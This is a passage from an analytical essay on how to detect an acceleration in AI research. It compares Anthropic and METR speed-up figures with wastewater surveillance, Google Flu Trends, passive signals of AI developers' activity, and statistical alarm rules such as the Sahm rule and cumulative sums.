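Official statistics change after publication. The American government first estimated that GDP fell at an annual rate of 0.3% in early 2025, then revised this to 0.2%, 0.5% and, in its annual revision, 0.6%. Economists call each version a vintage and archive old vintages to see what people knew at the time.

Without the archive, an indicator can look more useful than it was. In 1991 the economists Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested whether the American leading index helped to predict industrial production. The revised index did, but the figures forecasters had at the time hardly helped at all.

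METR kept vintages when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic was about to revise the report, so METR published one review of the original text and another that covered the expected changes, and recommended the first to readers. METR found, among other problems, that Anthropic's summary of its staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, was released. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. A check of how well Anthropic judged the risk in February should therefore exclude the later evidence.

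Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report retroactively changed its rating of a February risk from "very low" to "low". Readers who saw only the August version would not know that Anthropic had been more confident in February.

### Anthropic's speed-up figures in 2026

During 2026, Anthropic and METR published several figures for how much faster Anthropic's research or models were advancing. The figures measure at least two different things, though they look like successive estimates of one number.

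A slope ratio is an acceleration factor calculated from a capability index. It includes every cause of faster progress, whereas an AI-caused speed-up includes only AI's contribution. If an index rises twice as fast as before, and half of the increase in pace comes from extra chips and half from AI, the slope ratio is 2. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.5 times the old one, so the AI-caused speed-up is 2/1.5, or about 1.33.

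The slope ratio can also be smaller than the AI-caused speed-up. If good ideas have become so hard to find that progress without AI would have slowed to 0.7 times its old pace, an AI-caused speed-up of 2 produces a slope ratio of only 1.4. Mowshowitz considers a milder version of this effect as a possible reason why Anthropic's index had not risen faster by August, but doubts it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports both quantities. The slope ratio was 1.86 if the trend broke at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it broke at Opus 4.6. The second figure depends heavily on one large jump between two models released only two months apart. Anthropic nevertheless judged that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress, and according to Mowshowitz it did not believe that AI had caused the jump. Anthropic corrected the card the day after publication,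 partly to clarify that its index was a separate version of Epoch AI's public one.

The early-warning threshold in Anthropic's August risk report was a doubling of the pace of progress attributable to automated AI research. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates the report to 14 August, but the report covered events only up to 15 July. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Axios quotes the company as saying it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

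The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2 and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". When METR did the calculation with the unpublished numbers, one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative summary than "less than two".

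A numerical example illustrates METR's objection. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), there is about a 46% chance that the true value is above 2. Anthropic thought its central estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but not to near zero. "Not yet" fairly described the central estimate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that Anthropic was confident of being below the threshold.

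Later documents used other wording again. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model's ability to accelerate the company's research as "in line with current trends". That gives no factor, and a model could be in line with a trend that was itself accelerating. The remaining figures in this table come from Mowshowitz's November post:

| Published in 2026 | Document | Figure or wording | What it measures |
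|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview system card | 1.86 or 4.28 | Slope ratio |
| April | Mythos Preview system card | Well short of 2 | AI-caused speed-up |
| August | Public risk report | "Not yet" 2 | AI-caused speed-up |
| November | METR's review of the private risk report | 1.97 | Acceleration implied by one indicator |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 system card | "In line with current trends" | One model's effect on research |
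| Late September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | A "speedup", which could mean either quantity |
| By early November | Haiku system card | About 1.7 | Slope ratio |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 1.9 | Slope ratio |

Plotted on one chart, all these figures could appear to show progress leaping in April, slowing in September and recovering by November, mostly because they measure different quantities. The 1.7 and 1.9 figures measure the same quantity, but the rise between them is partly a revision, because METR's data included models missing from the earlier estimate.

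Other measures of faster work don't belong on the chart. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025, but this share measures automation rather than the pace of progress.

The order of publication can also mislead. The Mythos 5.2 system card of 9 November contains METR's observations from 23 September, when METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out four days before the card but drew on information METR had received up to 29 October. An analyst who updated a nowcast whenever a document appeared would treat the older observations as the newest. They might also count some of the evidence twice, because the same early version of Mythos 5.2 appears in the assessment as "Model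 3 Early".

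## Wastewater surveillance and other passive signals

Anthropic's speed-up figures exist because the company decided to measure its own research and publish some of the results. Epidemic case counts depend on similar decisions, since they include only people who take a test and whose results reach a health agency. Epidemiologists can avoid this dependence by testing sewage, which contains waste from everyone connected to the sewers. AI developers also leave traces they do not choose to publish, such as their data centres' electricity use, which might reveal something about the pace of research.

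### From infection to trend

People infected with the COVID-19 virus shed pieces of its genetic material, RNA, in their stool, and some do so without ever feeling ill. Suppose *N* infected people each add *s* copies of viral RNA a day to the sewers (counting only copies that survive the journey), and *Q* litres of water a day reach the treatment plant. The concentration there is

C = N s / Q

The laboratory measures *C*, but epidemiologists want to know *N*, or at least whether it is growing.

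Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2*, report five and a half years of such measurements from Montpellier in southern France, where one plant serves about 450,000 people. A single scoop of sewage would depend too much on the time of day, so an automatic sampler collects small amounts over 24 hours and takes more when the flow is higher. The laboratory concentrates the sample, extracts the RNA and spreads it over about 26,000 tiny chambers. A chemical reaction then copies one chosen piece of the virus's genes, and any chamber that contained the piece lights up. If a tenth of the chambers light up, the average is −ln(0.9), or 0.105 copies per chamber, which makes about 2,700 copies in all. (The total is a little more than 2,600, the number of lit chambers, because some held two copies or more.)

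The next step is to correct for the amount of water. If 1,000 infected people each shed a billion copies a day into 100 million litres, the concentration is 10,000 copies per litre. If heavy rain then doubles the flow, the concentration drops to 5,000, although the number of infected people hasn't changed. Multiplying the concentration by the day's flow gives a trillion copies on both days.

This doesn't correct for changes in population. If tourists double a city's population and are infected at the same rate as residents, the daily load doubles while the infected share stays the same. Laboratories can instead divide by the concentration of pepper mild mottle virus, a plant virus that people excrete after eating peppers, since its quantity rises with the number of people. In Montpellier the two corrections gave very similar curves. Other places use different methods or none, and *Assessing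 normalization methods in wastewater based epidemiology* (2026), a review of 247 articles, found that researchers often didn't explain their choice. Comparing a city with its own past is therefore safer than comparing it with another city.

The last step is to find the trend, which takes several samples because single readings are noisy. In *Early detection of local SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks by wastewater surveillance*, Nauta, McManus and colleagues (2023) simulated a town where the number of people shedding the virus stayed constant, and found that the concentration still varied. Suppose each weekly reading has a standard error of 0.4 on a natural logarithmic scale, and infections double every two weeks, which raises the expected reading by 0.35 a week. The difference between two readings has an error of 0.57, so a single week's rise is weak evidence of growth. The slope of a line fitted through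 five weekly readings has an error of only 0.13, which makes the growth fairly clear, but by then infections have quadrupled.

None of these steps helps if *s* changes. Liabeuf and colleagues cite estimates that people infected with the Delta variant shed about 20% less virus than those with earlier variants, and people with Omicron 50–60% less. If shedding halves while infections double, the amount of virus in the sewage stays the same. In Montpellier's first Omicron wave, the sewage signal was low compared with the number of positive tests.

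The great advantage of sewage data is that people contribute to it without being tested or choosing to report anything. When France closed its national database of COVID-19 tests in June 2023, Liabeuf and colleagues had to rely on tests from one hospital, but the sewage series continued with the same sampler. Home testing, changes in testing rules and people's reluctance to see a doctor distort case counts but not sewage measurements.

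Coverage is still incomplete. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American system grew from 295 sites serving about 12% of the population to more than 1,800 serving about 45%. The main gaps are rural areas and homes without sewers.

### How much warning sewage gives

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many people hoped that sewage would show a new wave well before clinical tests did. In spring 2020, a Yale team led by Peccia, Zulli and Brackney took daily samples of sludge from a plant serving about 200,000 people around New Haven, Connecticut. Their paper, *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics* (2020), compares the samples with local tests and hospital admissions.

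The sludge signal was 6 to 8 days ahead of positive tests counted by the date the state reported them, but only 0 to 2 days ahead of tests counted by the date of the swab. Peccia and colleagues concluded that by the second comparison the sludge was "not a leading indicator". About six days of the apparent lead therefore came from slow test reporting, and faster laboratories could have provided most of the same warning without wastewater sampling.

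The sludge results had no such delay only because the team dated them by the day of sampling. The samples went into a freezer, and the laboratory analysed them later. Mark-Carew and colleagues found that in 2023 and 2024, American wastewater results took a median of seven days to get from the sewer to the national database. A seven-day delay would have eliminated nearly all of New Haven's lead.

Bibby, Bivins and colleagues (2021), in *Making waves*, estimated how far sewage results could plausibly lead clinical results, given realistic delays in both and quick tests for anyone with symptoms. They assumed that shedding in stool starts between two days before symptoms and three days after, that a sewage result takes one to three days from then, and that a clinical result arrives within three days of the first symptoms. In the best case for sewage, shedding starts two days before symptoms and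 the result comes a day later, four days before a clinical result that takes the full three days. In the worst case, shedding starts three days after symptoms and the sewage result takes another three days, so it arrives six days after a clinical result obtained on the day symptoms began. The lead would be longer where tests are scarce or many infections cause no symptoms.

Later studies have mostly found that sewage data lead clinical data, by amounts that depend on the virus and the clinical measure used for comparison. *SARS-CoV-2 surveillance in US wastewater* (Schenk, Rauch and colleagues, 2024) used data from 189 American treatment plants, and *Long-Term Sewage Survey of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV)* followed three viruses in Marseille.

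| Place and time | Compared with | Sewage signal |
|---|---|---|
| New Haven, spring 2020 | Positive tests, by sampling date | 0–2 days ahead |
| New Haven, spring 2020 | Hospital admissions | 1–4 days ahead |
| New Haven, spring 2020 | Positive tests, by reporting date | 6–8 days ahead |
| United States, 2023–2024 | COVID-19 hospital admissions | 2–12 days ahead |
| Montpellier, 2020–2023 | COVID-19 hospital admissions | 8–12 days ahead |
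| Marseille, 2021–2024 | COVID-19 diagnoses | 5 days ahead |
| Marseille, 2021–2024 | Influenza diagnoses | 9–10 days ahead |
| Marseille, 2021–2024 | RSV diagnoses | Behind |

Even the longer leads need some caution. Liabeuf and colleagues sampled once or twice a week, interpolated the days between, and then looked for the time shift that gave the best match. More than a quarter of the best shifts were not statistically significant. The team also notes that finding a lead in old data is different from forecasting a wave. *Estimating the COVID-19 prevalence from wastewater* concludes that sewage monitoring had no significant advantage over rapid tests in detecting new waves.

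*Evaluation of the pilot wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Norway* reports that sewage showed a wave building in the autumn of 2022 while the health institute's weekly reports still described infections as flat or stable. But at other times the readings varied so much that officials could not tell whether a weekly rise was real. Sewage can also show the end of a wave late, because people keep shedding the virus while they recover.

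### Watching for something new

Wastewater monitoring in Montpellier and New Haven tracked a virus already known to be present. With a new pathogen, the first task is to establish whether it is present at all. *Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2024), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explains that a negative result at a large treatment plant is weak evidence that a virus is absent, since it may be too dilute to detect. The report recommends concentrating on sentinel sites, smaller places where a new disease is likely to arrive before it reaches the wider population.

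International airports are the leading candidates for sampling sites. In one early study, tests of toilet waste found the COVID-19 virus on six of eight planes that each carried one known infected passenger. On long-haul flights to Australia, where passengers then went into quarantine, about one in eight positive results and nearly one in four negative results were wrong. The National Academies also advise planning the response before choosing where to sample. Testing each plane makes sense if officials will trace or quarantine its passengers. If they only want to warn hospitals, a pooled sample from many planes is enough and costs less.

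All of these tests look for known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads short fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software searches these fragments, called reads, for known viruses and suspicious new ones. Viruses are hard to find this way because almost everything in sewage comes from bacteria and other harmless sources. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined earlier sequencing data with infection rates. When 1% of a population caught COVID-19 in a week, between one read in 4 million and one in 2.6 billion came from the virus, depending on which study's data they used.

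From this they estimated the yearly cost, at one site, of collecting 100 reads from a new virus before it had infected a given share of the population:

| Virus and method | Before 1% are infected | Before 0.01% are infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, all genetic material | $52,000–$141,000 | $141,000–$5.9 million |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, all genetic material | $144,000–$11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
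| Like the COVID-19 virus, with probes | $69,000–$101,000 | $69,000–$287,000 |

Norovirus is cheaper to find because it infects the gut, so more of it ends up in sewage. The probes in the last row are molecules that pull out the genetic material of chosen viruses. They greatly reduce the cost but may miss unexpected viruses, and finding those is the main reason for using metagenomic sequencing.

The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), a US project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has tried to put this into practice. In announcing $3 million in funding for a year of expansion, it estimated that three very large sequencing runs a week would typically reveal a virus that sheds like influenza before about 2% of people in the monitored areas had caught it. When a reader of the announcement asked whether doctors would notice such an outbreak much earlier, the project replied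 that it was mainly worried about "stealth" viruses, which, like HIV, spread long before they cause distinctive symptoms. Faster results also help, because if infections double every three days, getting results nine days after sampling instead of 12 halves the number of people infected by the time of the warning.

The project now belongs to the non-profit SecureBio. SecureBio (2026) reported in March that its network had published 1.3 trillion reads and had once detected measles from a single case in an area of more than a million people. It had detected measles 21 more times since, and its fastest result had taken seven days. SecureBio notes that it would also have to count the cases it missed to know the system's sensitivity.

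A national system proposed by the think tank IFP would cost up to $100 million a year, including $44 million for nasal swabs from travellers at 20 American airports. The proposal's simulations suggest that the swabs would detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it.

### Google Flu Trends

Google tried to track influenza from another by-product of ordinary life, people's searches. Flu Trends, launched in 2008, was based on the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with a delay of one to two weeks. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search queries with several years of these figures and kept the 45 that matched best. They then fitted the equation

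logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ logit(Q)

where *P* is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, *Q* is the share of searches that used one of the 45 queries, and logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)). Searches were available within about a day, so Google could estimate *P* well before the CDC published it. On data that the engineers had not used to build the model, the match was very close.

Google Flu Trends badly underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and after Google revised the model, it began to overestimate. According to *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and colleagues, its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and during the winter of 2012–13 they reached more than double the CDC's figure. Its average error was more than 50% larger than that of a simple projection from the CDC's figures of two weeks earlier. Google stopped publishing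 the estimates in 2015.

With 50 million queries and only 1,152 data points to match, some queries were bound to fit by chance or because they also peaked in winter. The engineers removed searches about high school basketball for this reason, but they could not be sure they had caught every such query.

The other problem was that people can search for flu without having it. News reports about a bad flu season probably led many healthy people to look up symptoms. Google also changed its search engine, which began to suggest related searches and, from 2012, to list possible diagnoses when someone typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase flu searches even if no more people were ill. Since *Q* and *P* are both small, doubling the searches roughly doubles the estimate if β₁ is about 1.

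Searches were still useful when combined with other data. When Lazer and colleagues added Flu Trends to the projection from old CDC figures, its average error fell by about a quarter. The searches added more recent information, and the official figures could correct their drift.

### What AI developers give away

AI developers also produce signals as a by-product of their work. No working system appears to use these signals to estimate the pace of AI research, and the wastewater studies do not compare them with wastewater. The signals are easy to find, but they differ in how soon they appear and how much they reveal.

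Data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks the largest ones from satellite images and building permits, and estimates their power from details such as the cooling equipment. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a 300-megawatt site can run about 200,000 of them. Construction usually starts a year or more before the chips are running, so it gives early warning of a company's future computing power. Heat can show whether a site is in use. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, photographed xAI's data centre in Memphis from the air with a thermal camera and found at least 33 gas turbines running, more than the 15 for which xAI had applied for a permit.

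But buildings and heat don't show what the chips are doing. If a company raises research's share of its computing from 40% to 60%, research gets 50% more computing while electricity use hardly changes. The daily pattern of power use might help a little. Customers use AI less at night, but AI research agents can work around the clock, so a smaller gap between daytime and nighttime power use could be a sign of automated research. It could also mean that the company has started a long training run or gained customers on another continent.

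Chip purchases appear in suppliers' quarterly accounts, often months before all the chips are in use. The accounts rarely show which AI developer will use the chips, because many developers rent them from cloud companies. Revenue also rises when prices do or when buyers stockpile chips in case of export restrictions.

Job advertisements appear within days and can show what kind of work a company expects to need. If a developer stopped advertising for junior engineers and sought people to supervise AI agents instead, that would hint at automation. The number of advertisements is less informative, because it depends on funding and hiring may keep rising until late in the process.

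The frequency of a company's model releases is public, but it lags behind the research and depends on how the company divides its progress into releases. If a developer switches from an eight-point improvement every six months to a four-point improvement every three, it releases models twice as often while progressing at the same rate.

Publications can be most informative when they stop. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. If an AI developer suddenly stopped publishing on automated research, that might mean the work had become valuable. But companies also stop publishing to protect ordinary trade secrets, and outsiders might need a year to tell whether a developer had stopped publishing or was just between papers.

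### Inputs are not productivity

Most of these signals measure what goes into research. Suppose a company has computing power *C*, uses a share *u* of it for research, and makes *e* units of progress with each unit of research computing. Leaving aside diminishing returns, its pace of progress is

v = C u e

Outsiders can estimate *C*. If it doubled in a year while growing customer demand cut *u* from 50% to 40%, progress would become 1.6 times as fast with *e* unchanged. If AI research automation also raised *e* by half, progress would become 2.4 times as fast, but the data centres would look the same from the air.

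The comparison with sewage is weakest here. Epidemiologists need to know how much virus each infected person sheds only to estimate infections, and they can re-estimate it from clinical tests when a new variant arrives. The counterpart for AI is *e*, and an early warning of AI research automation has to detect a rise in *e* itself, which a signal that assumes *e* is constant can't do. Outside signals could still help rule out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for faster progress. If models began improving much faster while computing power grew at its usual rate, either research would have become more productive or companies would have moved computing to research from other uses.

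A total from a handful of companies would also be noisier than one from a large population. If the amount of virus each person sheds has a standard deviation equal to its mean, the total from 1,000 independent people varies by only about 3%. The total from five independent, equally variable companies would vary by about 45%.

Companies can hide their activity more easily than people can stop shedding a virus. They can rent chips through intermediaries, recruit without advertising and hold back papers, and they would have more reason to do so if regulators watched these signals. Signals can also drift when nobody is hiding anything, as happened with Google Flu Trends. An ordinary business decision, such as building data centres with their own power plants, could remove much of a company's electricity use from the grid's records.

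### Sentinel sites and evaluators inside companies

Detecting a change in *e* requires someone inside the company. In the National Academies' terms, the leading AI developers would be sentinel sites, since an acceleration would probably begin there. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest existing example. Unlike a satellite, an evaluator with access to internal models and records can find out how the company divides its chips and how much its researchers achieve with them.

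However, this gives up the main advantage of wastewater sampling, which is that it doesn't depend on the consent of the people it measures. An AI company decides whether to admit evaluators, what to show them and what they may publish. Sampling toilet waste from planes also requires cooperation, but from airports or airlines rather than from the passengers whose infections it would reveal.

A negative result from one company is weak evidence about the others. Suppose there are five leading developers, and an acceleration is equally likely to begin at any of them. If evaluators work at two of the five and have an 80% chance of noticing an acceleration that begins where they work, the chance of catching it at its source is 32%. Having evaluators at all five would raise this to 80%.

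The National Academies' advice to start from the response applies here too. A government that could require precautions from one developer would need to know which developer was speeding up. A figure for the whole industry might be enough if the government only wanted to prepare its own agencies.

Passive signals and sentinel sites could also work together. The National Academies propose routine sampling at airports, which officials would intensify if an outbreak began abroad. Similarly, an unexplained rise in a company's power use could prompt evaluators to examine how it was dividing its computing between customers and research. They would need records from before the rise, because they couldn't tell from a current research share of, say, 60% whether that share had changed.

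## Alarm rules, detection delay and false alarms

An evaluator with full access to a company's records still has to decide how large a change is worth reporting. An alarm rule sets this threshold in advance, so that nobody can move it after seeing the data. The rule also specifies which series to track and what to compare its latest figure with.

### The Sahm rule

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm, then at the Federal Reserve, proposed a rule that would start payments to households as soon as a recession began, without waiting for politicians to agree that there was one. As Sahm's *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* defines it, a recession has started when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest such average of the previous 12 months. If a_t is the average of the rates in month *t* and the two months before it, the alarm goes off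 when

a_t − min(a_(t−1), …, a_(t−12)) ≥ 0.5

Averaging prevents one odd month from setting off the alarm, but it also delays detection. If unemployment jumped by 0.6 points and stayed there, the average would rise by 0.2 points a month and pass the threshold only in the third month.

The unemployment rate is convenient because the government publishes it soon after the month ends and hardly revises it. According to Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, the only revisions come from a yearly update of the seasonal adjustment. Testing the Sahm rule on old data therefore gives results close to what people would have seen at the time.

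DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained* calls the rule's record flawless until 2024. Blanchflower and Bryson found in *The Sahm Rule and Predicting the Great Recession Across OECD Countries* that the rule dates the start of the recession that followed the December 2007 peak to the beginning of 2008. NBER's committee did not announce that recession until December 2008.

In July 2024 the three-month average reached 4.13%, up from a low of 3.6% a year earlier. The rise of 0.53 percentage points set off the alarm, but no recession followed. Unemployment had risen partly because immigration and other changes had brought more people into the labour market, some of whom had not yet found jobs. The rule responds to this in the same way as to a rise caused by layoffs. In October 2026 its reading was 0.00.

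The threshold of 0.5 also suits the United States better than other countries. Miyahara and Betschka (2026), in *Can the Sahm rule indicator signal recession in OECD countries?*, tested the rule in 32 mostly rich countries and found that each needed its own threshold. Even with those thresholds, according to the OECD's summary of their work, the rule caught only about two-thirds of recessions early, and about a third of its alarms came outside recessions. Blanchflower and Bryson found that almost everywhere outside the United States, the rule signalled the 2008 recession later than two quarters of falling GDP did.

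A rule tailored to one country can also fit that country's past too well. In *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data*, Sikand and Zhang (2026) built 95,832 candidate rules from Japanese unemployment and job vacancies. The rules they selected identify all 11 recessions between 1970 and 2021 without a false alarm. With so many candidates, some could match that history by luck, and only later recessions can show which of the selected rules are reliable.

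The nearest AI equivalent of the Sahm rule would compare the past year's gain on a capability index with earlier yearly gains. But frontier releases are too rare for the yearly gain to change smoothly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 9 November 2026. In Epoch AI's list of dated scores, the record a year earlier was 150.3, so the yearly gain was 23.7 points. Gemini 3 Pro then raised the record to 153.1 on 18 November 2025. Nine days after Fable's release, the yearly gain would therefore fall to 20.9 points if the record were still 174.

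### Baselines for outbreaks and currency crises

Forty flu cases may be normal in January and alarming in July, so an outbreak rule has to allow for the season. The statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues published the standard method in 1996, for use by the public health laboratories of England and Wales. To judge this week's count, it looks at the same week in each of the past five years and the three weeks on either side, which gives 35 earlier counts. It fits a trend to them, gives less weight to weeks that had outbreaks of their own, and calculates an expected count μ. The alarm threshold is

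U = μ × (1 + (2/3) × z × √(φμ + v) / μ)^(3/2)

Here φ measures how much more the counts vary than independent cases would, and *v* is the uncertainty in μ. With *z* set at 2.58, an ordinary week has about a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding the threshold. The exponents in the formula allow for the fact that counts can go much further above their average than below it. If μ is 20, φ is 1.5 and *v* is 4, the threshold is about 37 cases. Ignoring the extra variation and the uncertainty would lower it to 33 and cause more false alarms.

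An agency that applied this rule to 2,000 organisms would still get about ten false alarms a week. The alarms are useful only if they take little work to check, so epidemiologists treat them as a reason to investigate, not as proof of an outbreak.

AI progress has no obvious season, but its baseline is hard to choose. Farrington's method gives past outbreaks less weight because they end, and the old baseline then applies again. The AI speed-up of 2024 has not ended, so analysts have to choose a baseline from before or after it began, and that choice can double the acceleration factor.

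The economists Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart took another approach to currency crises, in which a country's money suddenly loses much of its value. In *The Twin Crises* (1999), they studied 76 such crises in 20 countries. A signal counted as correct if a crisis followed within 24 months. For each indicator, they counted the months in four groups:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
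|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The noise-to-signal ratio compares how often the indicator signals in quiet times with how often it signals before crises:

noise-to-signal = [B/(B + D)] / [A/(A + C)]

If an indicator signals in 40 of 100 months before crises and in 40 of 400 quiet months, its noise-to-signal ratio is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. An indicator with a ratio of 1 would be worthless, because it would signal at the same rate in quiet months as before crises. Kaminsky and Reinhart chose the threshold that minimized this ratio and expressed it as a percentile of each country's history, so that a volatile country needed a larger change to set off a signal.

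Minimising the ratio of the false-alarm rate to the detection rate can produce a rule that rarely gives a signal. If a stricter threshold gave signals in only 10 of the 100 months before crises and 4 of the 400 quiet months, the ratio would fall to 0.1, but the rule would miss 90% of the months before crises. For AI, the detection rate is the greater problem, because the speed-up of 2024 is the only example from which to estimate it.

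### Adding up small surprises

A small but lasting change may never produce one dramatic reading. The cumulative-sum rule, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory inspection, adds up modest surprises until they are too many to be chance:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The alarm goes off when the running sum S_t exceeds the threshold *h*. Each reading z_t is measured in standard deviations above its normal average. A reading raises the sum only if it exceeds the allowance *k*, and a run of ordinary readings brings the sum back to zero. With *k* = 0.5, successive readings of 1.5, −0.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.8 give sums of 1.0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.6. If *h* = 2, the alarm goes off at the fifth reading, although no single reading was as high as 2.

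The choice of *h* determines both kinds of error. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, *k* is 0.5 and the true average rises by one standard deviation, the average results are:

| Threshold *h* | Detection delay | Time between false alarms | Delay with quarterly data | Between false alarms with quarterly data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 periods | 39 periods | 1 year | 10 years |
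| 4 | 8 periods | 340 periods | 2 years | 85 years |

These figures already allow for someone checking the sum every period. An ordinary statistical test does not. An analyst who tested for acceleration every quarter, with a 5% chance of error each time, would have up to a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in five years. (The chance is somewhat lower in practice because successive tests share most of their data.)

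On Epoch's index, the record rose by an average of 3.7 points a quarter between the end of September 2024 and the end of June 2026, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A shift of one standard deviation would raise the pace to 5.1 points a quarter, an acceleration factor of about 1.4. The strict rule would take two years to detect that change. Doubling the pace would be a shift of 2.6 standard deviations. The strict rule would detect it in two or three quarters, and the lenient rule in one or two quarters.

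Monthly readings wouldn't speed up detection much. Only 13 models set records in the 22 months from September 2024 to June 2026, and nine of those months would show no gain.

The sum was zero in mid-2026. If GPT-6 Astra's 169 counts as the record for the third quarter, the sum rose to 1.5 by the end of September, and Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 1.9 in November. That is just under the lenient threshold and less than half the strict one, but the quarter is not over.

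The sum is too close to the lenient alarm's threshold to base a decision on. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch had just changed how it estimates the index, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. One point is 0.7 standard deviations here, enough to set off the alarm or move the sum well away from its threshold.

The baseline is also uncertain because it covers only seven quarters. Its average has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the normal pace were really 4.2 points a quarter instead of 3.7, the strict rule would give a false alarm about every ten years instead of every 85.

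A single jump can also set off a rule meant for lasting changes. A quarter with a gain of 11 points would be more than five standard deviations above normal and would trigger the strict alarm by itself. Capping each reading at 3 would prevent this, since one quarter could then add at most 2.5 to the sum. However, the cap would delay the alarm if the jump was the start of a lasting change.

### A test on invented accelerations

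Ho and colleagues tested how soon an alarm based on a capability index could go off. They had no real take-off to study, so they simulated one. In a typical run, they simulated 600 AI models over ten years. The models' true capability rose steadily, with some random noise, until a chosen date, when the pace increased by a factor of two, four or eight. They also simulated 30 benchmarks whose difficulty kept rising at the old pace. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between 5% and 95%.

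The detection method used only these scores. It estimated each model's capability from them, picked out the frontier models and fitted two straight lines that met at a break, whose date it also estimated. It reported an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and the method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a doubling.

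This speed came with a very high false-alarm rate. When Ho and colleagues simulated histories with no acceleration, the method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They therefore recommend using the method only to flag possible accelerations for people to investigate.

The simulation's detection delays should be read alongside its false alarm rates. A method that often reports an acceleration when nothing has happened will sometimes do so just after a real one begins, and the simulation then records a quick detection that was partly luck. The simulation also assumed favorable data conditions, with about 60 models a year and no release delays.

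Ho and colleagues then ran the method on real scores. It found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. Their threshold was 2, so the method raised no alarm. An estimate from so few models cannot distinguish 1.95 from 2, and the outcome therefore depended on the choice of a round number as the threshold. They also ran the analysis more than a year after the break, with data from all the later models. They call their method ad hoc and suggest that techniques from sequential testing, which include the cumulative sum, might reduce the false alarms.

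### A bend, a jump or a curve

Epoch AI repeated the search with 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to late 2025. The best-fitting break fell on 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85. The data were about 5.7 times as probable under a trend with a break as under a straight line (a Bayes factor of 5.7).

Epoch repeatedly resampled the data and refitted the lines to see how much the estimates varied. The middle 90% of the speed-up factors ranged from 1.3 to 3.1, and the middle 90% of the break dates ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. More than a year after the change, analysts could be fairly confident that progress had sped up, but they could not date the change to within a year.

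A line with one bend also cannot represent a sudden jump, because its two segments must meet. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared eight shapes. Three used straight lines: a single line, a line with one possible bend, and separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and for other models. The other five were curves, the steepest of which was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

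A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch judged the curve shapes by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each shape to the earlier AI models, predicted the scores for the following six months, then added one more model and repeated. It chose the six-month period in advance so that it could not pick the one that gave the most striking answer. One version of the data filled in daily values between records, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

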